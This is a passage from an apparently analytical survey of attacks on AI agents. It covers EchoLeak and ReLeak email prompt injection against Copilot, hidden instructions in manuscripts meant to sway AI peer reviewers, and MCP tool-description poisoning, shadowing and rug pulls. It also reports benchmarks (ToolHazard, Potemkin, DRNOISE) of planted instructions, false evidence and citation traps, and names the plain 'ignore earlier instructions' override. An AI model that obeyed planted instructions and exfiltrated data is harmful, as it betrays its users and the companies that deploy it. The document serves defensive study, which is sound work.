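Five days after the disclosure, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explained more generally that an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. EchoLeak needed all three.

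| Condition | In EchoLeak | How to remove it | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The employee's mail, files and chats | Let the assistant search only published documents | Answers about the company's own work |
| Untrusted content | The stranger's email | Keep outside mail out of the model's input | Summaries of mail from customers and suppliers |
| Outgoing channel | An image request relayed by Teams | Stop answers from causing any outside request | Outside images, links and web tools |

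The attack required private data to steal, an email containing an instruction for the model to follow, and an outgoing channel to carry the data from the employee's chat window to the attacker's server.

Willison says vendors usually respond to such attacks by blocking the channel that lets data out. This tends to disrupt users least, but it works only if the vendor finds every such channel. He has little faith in products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

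In 2026, Microsoft also gave companies more control over untrusted content. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a rule that administrators can use to stop Copilot from drawing on email from outside domains, including email that has already arrived. The same site's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a scanner that checks incoming mail for planted instructions and quarantines suspicious messages before they reach the inbox. The scanner restricts users less than the rule does, but it is another classifier and could miss an email as carefully worded as EchoLeak's.

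Reddy and Gujral are inconsistent about how much such a rule would achieve. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if an assistant never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet in their table of defences, they mark an internal-only default as failing to prevent zero-click theft, possibly because users could override the default and ask for outside mail. The table is theoretical in any case. They describe its ticks in one sentence as results from "our tests", but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

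All three ways of breaking the combination are blunt. A more precise defence would let the assistant read outside mail but label whatever came from it and block only dangerous uses of that content. The CaMeL system, discussed later, tries to do this.

### ReLeak, a year later

Ravia's team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three begin with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary request. The data then leaves through an image address in one attack, a link to a saved file in another, and code in the third, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Copilot's sandbox, the closed environment for running code, should have blocked outgoing traffic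 according to its documentation, but it did not.

The image attack in Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) closely resembles the one from 2025. After Microsoft closed the route through Teams, the researchers found that Bing, another permitted Microsoft site, would pass the data from the browser to the attacker's server. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published with EchoLeak.

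Microsoft patched the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no customers affected. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". That verdict should be treated with caution because Cato sells products that protect AI systems and benefits when companies worry about such attacks. The flaws are harder to dismiss, because Microsoft patched them. They prove that there were still ways to get data out, but not how often such attacks succeed. The rule against outside email should stop all three attacks if an administrator has switched it on.

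The Next Web reported that in June 2026 the data security company Varonis disclosed a similar weakness, SearchLeak, which could let an attacker steal an employee's emails, calendar entries and files if the employee clicked a link to a genuine microsoft.com address. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that Barracuda, which sells email security, found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. These emails are evidence that criminals have attempted such attacks, but not that they have stolen anything this way.

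### Hidden instructions for peer reviewers

An attacker can also use a crafted document to influence a decision, which doesn't require extracting data. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions in manuscripts on arXiv, a public archive of scientific papers. The instructions, often in white or microscopic letters, were meant for language models that reviewers use to do their work. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, examined 18 such manuscripts and found four types of instruction, from a simple demand for a positive review to a detailed framework for assessing the paper.

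Lin rejects the defence that the hidden text was a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. Someone who only wanted to catch a cheating reviewer could have asked for an odd word in the review instead of praise. There may well be more than 18 such manuscripts, since authors can remove the hidden text after the review.

The evidence on whether these instructions work is mixed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one that researchers had found in a real manuscript. It called for a positive review that mentioned no weaknesses. The model pointed out weaknesses anyway, and its rating was very high with or without the hidden text, so the instruction had little room to raise it. But *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of reported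 weaknesses across several review systems. These results are compatible, because a crude instruction may have no effect on a paper the model already rates highly, while a better one may raise the rating of a weak paper.

According to Lin, Elsevier forbids reviewers to use AI, whereas Springer Nature allows limited use if they disclose it. A ban protects authors and editors only as far as reviewers obey it, and the hidden instructions are aimed at those who might not.

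An attack on a review system can work without two of the three conditions for data theft, private data and an internet connection, because the attacker wants only a favourable review. The system can't avoid the third, untrusted content, because its job is to read strangers' manuscripts. A company faces the same problem when it uses an assistant to rank job applications or bids for a contract.

Software can stop the white letters by removing text that a human reader wouldn't see, but authors have subtler options. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points, which could matter for a paper near the acceptance threshold. In another study, BadScientist, AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to AI-generated manuscripts that reported no real experiments.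 Neither method uses a hidden command that a filter could find. The rewriting study also found that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. If wording that raises one AI reviewer's score tends to raise the others' scores too, an editor gains less protection from using three AI reviewers than from asking three people.

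## Poisoned tools: the WhatsApp demonstration and ToolHazard

EchoLeak's planted text had to sit in an inbox until a search retrieved it. Someone who makes tools for agents can reach the model's input more directly. An agent can't use a tool until it has read the tool's description, which the tool's maker writes. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a tool's description could make an agent act against its user, even if the agent never used the tool.

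### How an agent learns about a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and TechInformed lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the coding program Cursor among the products that have adopted it.

The tools run on a server, which can be a program on the user's own computer or a remote service. The AI application contains a client that requests a list of tools from each server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the official specification that covers this exchange, describes a weather tool as an example. Its list entry has a name, a one-sentence description and a schema that requires one argument, a location written as text. The client puts this information into the model's input. When the model writes a call to the tool, the client passes the call to the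 server, which runs the tool's code and returns a result. The model's input normally includes the description and the result but not the code.

MCP standardises the format of these messages but does not ensure that they are truthful. Model Context Protocol (2025), an earlier version of the documentation, advises applications to distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, and to get the user's consent before calling any tool. But the protocol cannot enforce this advice, as the US National Security Agency points out in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

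Distrusting descriptions is also hard in practice, because a description is useful only if it influences the model. Even an honest description might tell the model which date format to use, or that a shopping basket expires after 24 hours. According to Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, applications typically load descriptions as privileged, system-level text, unlike the untrusted data that most defences examine. The model therefore receives a third party's text alongside the application's own instructions. If the user has connected several servers, the model receives all their descriptions in the same input, and the format doesn't stop one server's description from giving instructions about another server's tools.

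### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs first described the problem in its *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025. The researchers gave Cursor a tool for adding two numbers. Its description also contained instructions for the agent to read private files and pass their contents to the tool in a spare argument. Cursor handed over a configuration file and the user's keys for logging in to other computers. In a second experiment, a similar description made Cursor redirect emails that it sent through a separate, trusted email tool, an attack the researchers called shadowing.

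A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack that combined shadowing with a delayed change to a tool's description. The agent had access to a trusted server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to an attacker's server that offered a random fact of the day. The fact tool's description was harmless when the user installed it. The second time the attacker's server started, it supplied a new description containing false technical rules for sending WhatsApp messages. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent followed these rules, sent the message to the attacker's number and attached the user's chat history, which it had looked up earlier.

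WhatsApp's encryption did not help, because the attacker was the recipient and encryption does not hide messages from their recipient. Isolating the fact tool's code would not have helped either, because the agent never ran that code. The agent was again a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The researchers reported that the theft was easy but gave no success rate.

### Why approval did not help

The user had approved the fact tool, but with its old description. Some clients showed users a tool's description at installation but did not notify them when it changed. Invariant Labs calls such a change a rug pull. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time. A server can notify the client of changes, but a malicious one can choose not to send the notification. It could also change the description only briefly or only for selected users, which Invariant Labs warns would make the attack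 hard to trace.

The user had a second chance to stop the attack, because Cursor asked for confirmation before sending each message. The confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The stolen messages were further along the same line, and the user would have had to scroll sideways to see them.

Approving tools one at a time can also miss dangers that arise from combining them. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the danger came from having both tools' descriptions in the same input. The fact tool itself did nothing harmful, and the WhatsApp tool did what the agent asked.

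TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) reports that Microsoft guidance dated 30 June describes a similar attack on a finance department. A team adds an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details, and a manager approves it. A later update changes only the tool's description. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the service with its request. The agent has permission for every step. Microsoft reports that attackers used these techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it names no victims and gives no numbers. It advises companies to review a changed description as carefully as a changed system prompt, since either can redirect an agent.

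### Descriptions, results and code

An attacker can also plant instructions in what a tool returns. In a follow-up experiment, Invariant Labs dispensed with the malicious server and just sent the victim a WhatsApp message. The agent read it while listing recent chats and then leaked the user's contacts. The WhatsApp tool met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft by itself, since it gave the agent private messages, text from strangers and a way to send data out. This version of the attack was somewhat harder. The researchers had to adapt their text to the format of the tool's results, and they suspected that developers train models to give results less authority than descriptions. (A result can also mislead an agent with false facts and no command, as in the Potemkin experiments.)

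The third place to attack is the tool's code. The attacker doesn't need to fool the model, because an agent can follow the user's instructions perfectly and still leak data through the tool. In 2025, someone copied the official code for sending email through the company Postmark and published it under the same name on npm, a public software library. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, reports that the first fifteen versions worked properly and the next added a line that sent the attacker a copy of every email. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September and reports that the package was described as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

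Three common defences cover different parts of this problem. With pinning, the client records the approved version of a tool and refuses to use a different version without new approval. The record is usually a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. A digital signature proves who issued a description or message and that nobody has altered it since. A consistency check compares a tool's description with what its code does.

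| Defence | Description | Returned result | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Stops later changes, but not text that was already malicious at approval | No help, because results are supposed to vary | Stops later changes to a local package, but a remote server can change its code unseen |
| Signature | Identifies the author, who may be the attacker | Identifies the server, but doesn't vouch for strangers' text in the result | Can expose an impostor if the client requires the real publisher's signature |
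| Consistency check | Can find instructions that have nothing to do with the code | No help | Might find hidden functions, but needs access to the code |

Pinning the description would have stopped the WhatsApp attack, but signing it would not have, because the attacker owned the server and could have signed both descriptions. In the Postmark case, a user who had pinned version fifteen would have been safe, but would have had to review every later update, including security fixes. The NSA recommends signing messages and giving them expiry times. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, and also controlling the flow of data between servers, which is closer to the approach of CaMeL, discussed later.

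### Checking a description against the code

In 2026, Song and colleagues tested a way to check whether a tool's description matches its code. A language model first summarises the code without seeing the description. It then compares this summary with the description and flags the tool if the description contains an action or requirement that the code doesn't support. The random-fact tool's second description should fail this check easily, because the tool's code has nothing to do with WhatsApp. But someone would have to run the check again after the description changed.

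The researchers tested the check on 503 tools, 377 with poisoned descriptions and 126 harmless. With Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, it classified 93.8% of the tools correctly, missing 3.5% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagging 12.7% of the harmless ones. The paper's error analysis gives slightly different totals of 16 misses and 15 false alarms, or 4.2% and 11.9%.

Detectors given only the descriptions did much worse. One called PromptArmor missed 60.7% of the poisoned tools. Another, a language model given a simple instruction to look for injections, missed none but also flagged 91.3% of the harmless tools. This supports the idea that the code contains information the descriptions lack. The results also depended heavily on the model running the check. Microsoft's Phi-4 missed few attacks but flagged 31% of the harmless tools, while the older Vicuna-7B missed 98% of the attacks.

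The accuracy figure understates the importance of false alarms because three-quarters of the test tools were poisoned. A detector that flagged every tool would have scored 75%. If only 100 of 10,000 tools were poisoned, the check would catch about 97 of them and flag about 1,260 harmless ones, or about 13 false alarms for every poisoned tool caught. Nearly all the false alarms in the study involved tools described as doing more than their simplified test code did. Real products might cause fewer false alarms, or exaggerated advertising might cause just as many.

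The check also needs the source code, which remote servers often don't provide. Song and colleagues assumed the code itself was harmless, so their results don't show whether the check would have caught the Postmark package. They acknowledge that an attacker could put misleading comments in the code to deceive the model running the check. In two cases, the poisoned description partly hijacked that model, which then failed to produce a usable verdict.

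### Generating hostile environments with ToolHazard

Neither pinning nor a consistency check covers the results a tool returns, so the agent itself must resist instructions planted in them or rely on other safeguards. Developers can train agents to resist, but this requires many realistic practice environments, which are slow to write by hand. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) used language models to generate them.

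The process starts with example tasks from two existing collections. A model infers what kind of system each task belongs to, such as a hospital's patient records or a hotel's bookings, and lists the system's data, rules and tools. The model then turns this plan into a working Python program. The program is stateful, so if an agent cancels a booking, later searches show it as cancelled. Two other agents test the tools and discard faulty environments. A simulator fills each remaining environment with data and writes a task that takes the agent about 16 steps on average.

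An attacking agent then looks for fields where it can plant an instruction. Each field must hold free text that one tool can change and another returns, such as a patient's medical history. The attacking agent watches a normal run of the task and keeps only the fields that the target agent reads, preferring those read early. It invents a harmful task that suits the environment, presents it in one of six kinds of persuasive text and adds that text to the field. In one example, a patient's record included an instruction to create a new hospital department.

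Ordinary programs score each task by checking the final data against several conditions. The score is the share of conditions met, so an attack can partly succeed. Three students reviewed the test environments and found that the programs agreed with human judgement more than 95% of the time. Mou and colleagues report a cost of about $0.59 per environment and $0.05 per attack.

The benchmark has 87 tasks in 28 environments, with 512 tools. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded for each of the six kinds of text, the average of those six rates, and the average percentage of the users' own tasks that the agent completed while under attack.

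| Model | Plain override | Forged user message | Fake conversation | Changed success rule | False requirement | Forged message with ready-made tool call | Average | User's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 51 | 33 | 45 | 45 | 59 | 39 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 71 | 58 | 50 | 30 | 76 | 48 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 23 | 24 | 36 | 63 | 33 | 30 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 56 | 47 | 43 | 33 | 66 | 42 | 70 |
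| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 73 | 73 | 75 | 40 | 73 | 56 | 82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 33 | 48 | 53 | 19 | 54 | 36 | 61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 37 | 43 | 32 | 14 | 31 | 27 | 38 |

The plain override, an old attack that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, rarely works any more. A developer who tested GPT-5 against it alone would have measured an attack success rate of about 1% and missed another attack that worked 59% of the time.

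The newer GPT and Gemini models resisted most attacks better than their predecessors but did worse against the false requirement, which tells the model it must complete the attacker's task before it can complete the user's. This attack's success rate against Gemini rose from 33% to 63%. Perhaps a model that is better at following a task's conditions is also more likely to follow fake ones, although Mou and colleagues did not test this. They suggest that stronger models may be more susceptible in general, because the small Qwen3-4B was harder to hijack than DeepSeek. But Qwen3-4B completed only 38% of its users' tasks, so it may also have been unable to complete the attackers' tasks.

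Attacks worked better when the agent read the planted text early in the task and when that text came near the end of a tool's result. They also worked better in free-form text than in structured formats such as JSON, which label each piece of data. Under MCP, servers can define such a structure, and clients should check results against it. This check can confirm that a patient's history is text, but not that it is harmless.

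These figures come from tests in artificial environments on models that are no longer the newest, and Mou and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of real-world risk. The attacker could change only the data that tools return, so the results also provide little evidence about poisoned tool descriptions or malicious code.

### Training on the generated attacks

For training, Mou and colleagues used 60 other environments and 1,040 examples. They first trained the two Qwen3 models to imitate successful runs without attacks. They then used reinforcement learning in environments with planted instructions, where the reward was

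R = R_task − R_injected.

The first term measures how much of the user's task the agent completed, and the second measures how much of the attacker's. An agent scores 1 if it completes only the user's task and 0 if it completes both tasks or neither, so it gains nothing by refusing to work.

To separate the effect of the attacks from that of extra practice, the researchers also trained models in the same two stages without any attacks. They tested all the models on their own benchmark and on AgentDojo, an older benchmark that other researchers wrote by hand. Each cell shows the share of users' tasks completed, followed by the attack success rate.

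| Model | ToolHazard benchmark | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 38.2% / 25.1% | 30.0% / 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained without attacks | 68.9% / 32.4% | 40.1% / 13.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with attacks | 70.7% / 22.8% | 41.7% / 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 67.6% / 36.1% | 43.1% / 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without attacks | 73.9% / 19.3% | 46.5% / 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with attacks | 75.9% / 18.1% | 52.1% / 18.3% |

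On the ToolHazard benchmark, training with attacks cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 36.1% to 18.1%. Training without attacks cut it to 19.3%, so including them made little difference for that model. It mattered more for Qwen3-4B, which became easier to hijack when trained without attacks, probably because it got better at completing any task, including an attacker's.

The gain carried over to the test environments, none of which appeared in the training data. It was clearest on AgentDojo, where attack success rates fell by roughly a third for Qwen3-8B and almost half for Qwen3-4B compared with training without attacks.

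The evidence that this resistance extends to unseen types of attack is weaker. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B on three of the six kinds of text and tested it on the other three. The attacks' success rate fell from 37.2% to 26.9%, which they take as a sign that the resistance generalises. However, the rate was 28.8% for the model trained without any attacks. The difference is about five cases out of 260 and could easily be chance. One of the supposedly unseen attacks also begins with a forged user message, much like one used in training.

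Both models completed more of their users' tasks after the training, and Mou and colleagues noticed no tendency to refuse legitimate work. But an agent that ignored every instruction in a tool's result would also score well on the benchmark, and they report no test of whether the trained models still follow a document that the user has told them to obey, such as a project's README file. At the prices they report, generating the environments and attacks cost a few hundred dollars at most, not counting the computing power for the training. They trained only small models because their computing power was limited.

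## A false world without commands: the Potemkin experiments

ToolHazard tested only planted instructions. In April 2026, Zhan and colleagues published tests of false evidence and structural traps. Their program, Potemkin, sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to deceive observers. To resist these attacks, an agent has to work out which of its observations are true, or notice that it is making no progress.

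### False passages in search results

One set of experiments tested agents as fact-checkers on 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with known verdicts. For each claim, the agent searched for evidence, received ten passages and judged the claim true or false, or declined to judge. Potemkin made one, three or five of the ten passages false, using text written by Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

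The researchers measured the drift rate, the share of verdicts that were wrong:

drift rate = wrong verdicts / (right verdicts + wrong verdicts).

An agent that notices conflicting evidence and declines to judge does not count as fooled. The measure includes mistakes the agent would have made anyway, which were 7.9% of verdicts when nobody tampered with the passages.

The average drift rate across five models was 40.2% with one false passage in ten, 55.8% with three, and 57.9% with five. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control most of what an agent reads.

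The researchers also varied the style of the false passages. Neutral text in the style of a news agency misled all five models most often, although the researchers had expected formal text full of citations to be the most persuasive. The average drift rate was 54.8% for the neutral style, 42.4% for the formal one and 36.9% for informal rumour. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has made models less likely to accept overtly persuasive text. They did not test this explanation, and the neutral text may have stated the false fact more directly.

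In a further experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical claims, one cautious, with phrases such as "results suggest", and one confident, with phrases such as "results prove". Models wrongly rejected 14.5% of the true claims when the wording was cautious and 6.8% when it was confident. They accepted false claims at similar rates, 43.1% with cautious wording and 45.7% with confident wording. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents penalize honest uncertainty, and that an attacker could suppress a true claim by hedging it.

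That conclusion rests on very few cases. The percentages correspond to about ten errors in 69 judgements for cautious wording and five in 73 for confident wording, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect also varied by model. Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3 made more errors on hedged true claims, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no difference, and Qwen2.5 made fewer.

### Invented papers that cite one another

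To test the other main attack, the researchers asked agents to review the scientific literature on topics such as Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. The agents could search for papers, open them and list their references. They worked in a frozen copy of part of Semantic Scholar, a public index of research. The copy contained 9,878 real papers, to which Potemkin added invented ones. A search might return an invented survey whose references led to other invented papers and then, after two, three or five steps, back to the survey.

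The trap entry rate is the share of runs in which the agent visited at least one invented paper. Wasted steps are the share of the agent's moves through the citation graph that went to invented papers.

Qwen2.5 entered the trap in 96.1% of runs, GPT-4o in 94.6%, DeepSeek-V3 in 74.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3% and Llama-3 in 5.6%. Once inside, agents wasted about 55% of their steps on average, whatever the length of the loop. These experiments and the fact-checking tests took about 11,000 runs in total.

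Zhan and colleagues' abstract describes agents collapsing into "infinite loops", but agents kept returning to the same invented papers in only 0.9% of 2,308 runs. The agents were limited to ten tool calls, and those that entered a trap made about four moves through the graph, two of them to invented papers. A program that detected loops would therefore have saved few steps.

The traps often did more serious damage to the finished review than to the agent's schedule. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 confidently listed an invented survey among the key papers on Adam, so a trap meant to waste their time also gave them false evidence. The agents' beliefs about the papers also affected whether they entered a trap. Across the five models, the agents entered 55.4% of the time when the fakes were convincing and supposedly came from prestigious venues, compared with 26.4% when the fakes had obvious flaws. Potemkin's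 traps are therefore a less pure example of a structural trap than the supplier's circle of links, which could delay an agent that believed nothing false.

### Agents that never reached the trap

Llama-3's entry rate of 5.6% is weak evidence of resistance, because the model hardly used its tools. It usually read the search results and answered. It both opened a paper and followed a list of references in only eight of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in seven of those.

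Zhan and colleagues therefore also report entry rates for only the runs in which an agent did both. The rate rises from 25.3% to 50.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 74.7% to 95.6% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures are also an imperfect measure of gullibility, since an agent that explores more has more chances to meet a fake, but they are more useful to someone whose agent has to explore to do its job.

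The researchers also tried Llama-3 with Reflexion, a method that prompts an agent to review and correct its own work. With Reflexion, Llama-3 used the tools properly in 11.4% of runs, up from 1.8%, and the entry rate in those runs fell from 87.5% to 68.6%. The researchers call this a real gain in robustness, but the 87.5% rate comes from only eight runs, so the difference could be chance.

### The 2026 models

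The researchers repeated the main tests on five newer models, with up to 100 scenarios each. Half of the passages in the fact-checking test were false, and the citation loops were three steps long.

| Model | Drift rate | Trap entry | Wasted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
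| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| Average | 42.5% | 72.7% | 35.9% |

The average drift rate fell from 58.4% for the older models to 42.5% for the newer ones. Average trap entry rose from 59.1% to 72.7% if Llama-3 is counted among the older models. Zhan and colleagues describe trap entry as essentially unchanged, which is true only if Llama-3 is left out of that group.

The averages also hide opposite trends. GPT-5.2 entered far fewer traps than GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered more than twice as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of Claude's increase may come from using tools more, since the older model entered about half the traps when it explored properly. Qwen3.5 is the clearest example of why one test can't replace the other. Its drift rate was close to average, but it entered a trap in 99 of 100 runs.

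### Does resisting one attack make the other worse?

Zhan and colleagues go further and write that resistance to one attack "often increases vulnerability to the other", but their own tables don't support this. Among both the older and the newer models, those with lower drift rates also tended to have lower trap entry rates. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two measures is 0.8 for the five older models and 0.5 for the newer ones, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

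Five models are too few to establish a positive relationship either. Two random rankings of five models would agree at least as closely as the older models' rankings about 7% of the time, and at least as closely as the newer models' rankings about 23% of the time. The correlation stays at 0.8 without Llama-3, whose trap result provides little information.

The researchers also present evidence from individual runs. They trained a simple classifier to predict from features of a run, such as its wording and tool calls, whether one attack would succeed, and then used it to predict the success of the other. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful attack above a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.67) when trained on false passages and tested on traps, and 0.58 (0.53 to 0.62) in the other direction.

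Scores this close to 0.5 suggest that different things make the two attacks succeed. They don't suggest a trade-off, which would tend to push the scores below 0.5. Zhan and colleagues reasonably draw the more modest conclusion that a developer has to test for each attack separately.

The Potemkin experiments also briefly tested two defences, a filter that removes text to which a language model assigns low probability and an instruction to scrutinise what tools return. Each reduced the success rate of the traps from 48.5% to zero. The success rate of false passages fell from 41% to 22% with the filter and to 14% with the instruction. But the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83% to 48% with the filter and to 54% with the instruction.

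### A limit on what any agent can detect

Some deceptions would defeat even a perfect reasoner. In the earlier bank letter example, the agent should pay the new account if the letter is genuine and the supplier has changed banks, but the old account if the letter is forged. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. Let P₀ be the probability distribution over everything the agent might observe if the letter is genuine, and P₁ the distribution if it is forged.

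However the agent reasons, there is some set S of observations that lead it to treat the letter as forged. It makes a mistake if the letter is genuine and its observations fall in S, or if the letter is forged and they fall outside S. The probability of a mistake is therefore

½ P₀(S) + ½ (1 − P₁(S)) = ½ − ½ (P₁(S) − P₀(S)).

The total variation distance between the two worlds, TV, is the largest difference between P₁(S) and P₀(S) that any choice of S can produce. This gives

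probability of a mistake ≥ (1 − TV) / 2.

Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the same expression for the smallest possible error in deciding between two hypotheses. If a forgery looks exactly like a genuine letter, TV is 0 and the agent can do no better than a coin toss. If small flaws in forgeries raise TV to 0.2, the agent will still be wrong at least 40% of the time.

The formula doesn't include the agent's intelligence, so a better model or a longer chain of reasoning can't beat the limit, and neither can stable goals. An agent does benefit from knowing how common forgeries are. If two-thirds of such letters are genuine, as in the earlier example, an agent that learns nothing from the letter can believe every one and be wrong only a third of the time.

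The argument also assumes that the agent must choose between two payments. *Le Cam's two-point method* (Han, 2021) states the general condition that no single action does well in both worlds. If the agent can hold the payment until someone has called the supplier, that action does well in both worlds, apart from the delay. This is a good reason to let agents decline to answer, as Zhan and colleagues did.

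The phone call is also a second source. Suppose it gives the right answer 90% of the time in either world and the attacker can't interfere with it. The chance of hearing "yes, we changed banks" is then 90% if the letter is genuine and 10% if it is forged, a difference of 0.8. An agent that relies only on the call is wrong 10% of the time, down from 40%. It may do slightly better by also considering the letter, if the letter sometimes contains an unmistakable flaw.

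Most of this benefit depends on the attacker not interfering with the second source. If a forger diverts the call in a quarter of cases and confirms the lie, the agent will hear a false confirmation for 32.5% of forged letters, and its overall error rate will rise from 10% to about 21%.

An agent can also use its training as a second source on well-known subjects, but not on private details such as a supplier's bank account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often detected that famous papers were missing from Potemkin's search results and relied on its training instead.

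### One false document among true ones

The limit explains why no agent can detect every deception, but not why agents fail when the truth is available. According to *TRIS* (2026), *PoisonedRAG*, an attack by Zou and colleagues, was the first systematic demonstration of poisoned retrieval for language-model systems. Each planted text had one part designed to match the user's question and another that supported a false answer. Five texts per question were enough to produce the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

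Later attacks needed fewer texts. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one document per question, written as an update. Each document presented the old answer as formerly correct, described invented events that had supposedly changed it, and attributed the new answer to supposed authorities. The attack succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. The tests used only a sample of each document collection, so the false document may have faced less competition than it would in the full collection.

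Research agents might do better, since they can keep searching until the evidence makes sense. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 invented business questions, such as which supplier had both a valid safety certificate and a perfect delivery record in March. No single document contained the answer, so the agent had to combine certificates, delivery logs and other records. Two separate chains of records led to the same answer. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document, such as a short trade review, that named the wrong supplier, and left all the true records in place.

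| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |

A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, lost only seven points, but it had answered just 13% of the questions correctly to begin with. Like Llama-3 in the citation traps, it had too little ability for the test to show much about its resistance.

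GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every run, but it stopped looking sooner. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it found a complete chain of records in 16 runs instead of 45. The researchers illustrate the problem with a simple model. Suppose an agent has seen the false answer and needs m more searches to refute it, and before each search it gives up with probability s. It will then accept the false answer with probability

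1 − (1 − s)^m.

If s is 20% and m is 5, that comes to 67%. A larger search budget doesn't change this figure, because the agent stops before using it up. The researchers did not estimate s or m for real agents. Stopping early also can't be the whole explanation, because in two of the runs they examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after reading records that refuted it.

The researchers then tried to help GPT-5.4, which had answered 12 of the 100 questions correctly in the baseline run. A general instruction to verify evidence raised this to 28. More specific instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67 in one case and 64 in another, but these instructions described the kind of deception the agent was about to meet. Replacing one chain of records with a document that directly stated the true answer raised it to 63. When the researchers put all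 the true records and the false document into the model's input, it answered 91 correctly.

GPT-5.4 was therefore far from the theoretical limit when it worked as an agent. The evidence was good enough to distinguish truth from falsehood, and the model could usually do so when somebody else had gathered the evidence. Better training should reduce failures of this kind, but it would not help against a perfect forgery with nothing to check it against.

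Two hoaxes outside the laboratory also contained clues that readers could have used to spot them. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a journalist who published a false article on his own website, ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. In Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström describes how her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two fake papers about it. Several chatbots presented the condition as real, even though at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. Some human scientists also cited the papers.

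### What makes a false document persuasive

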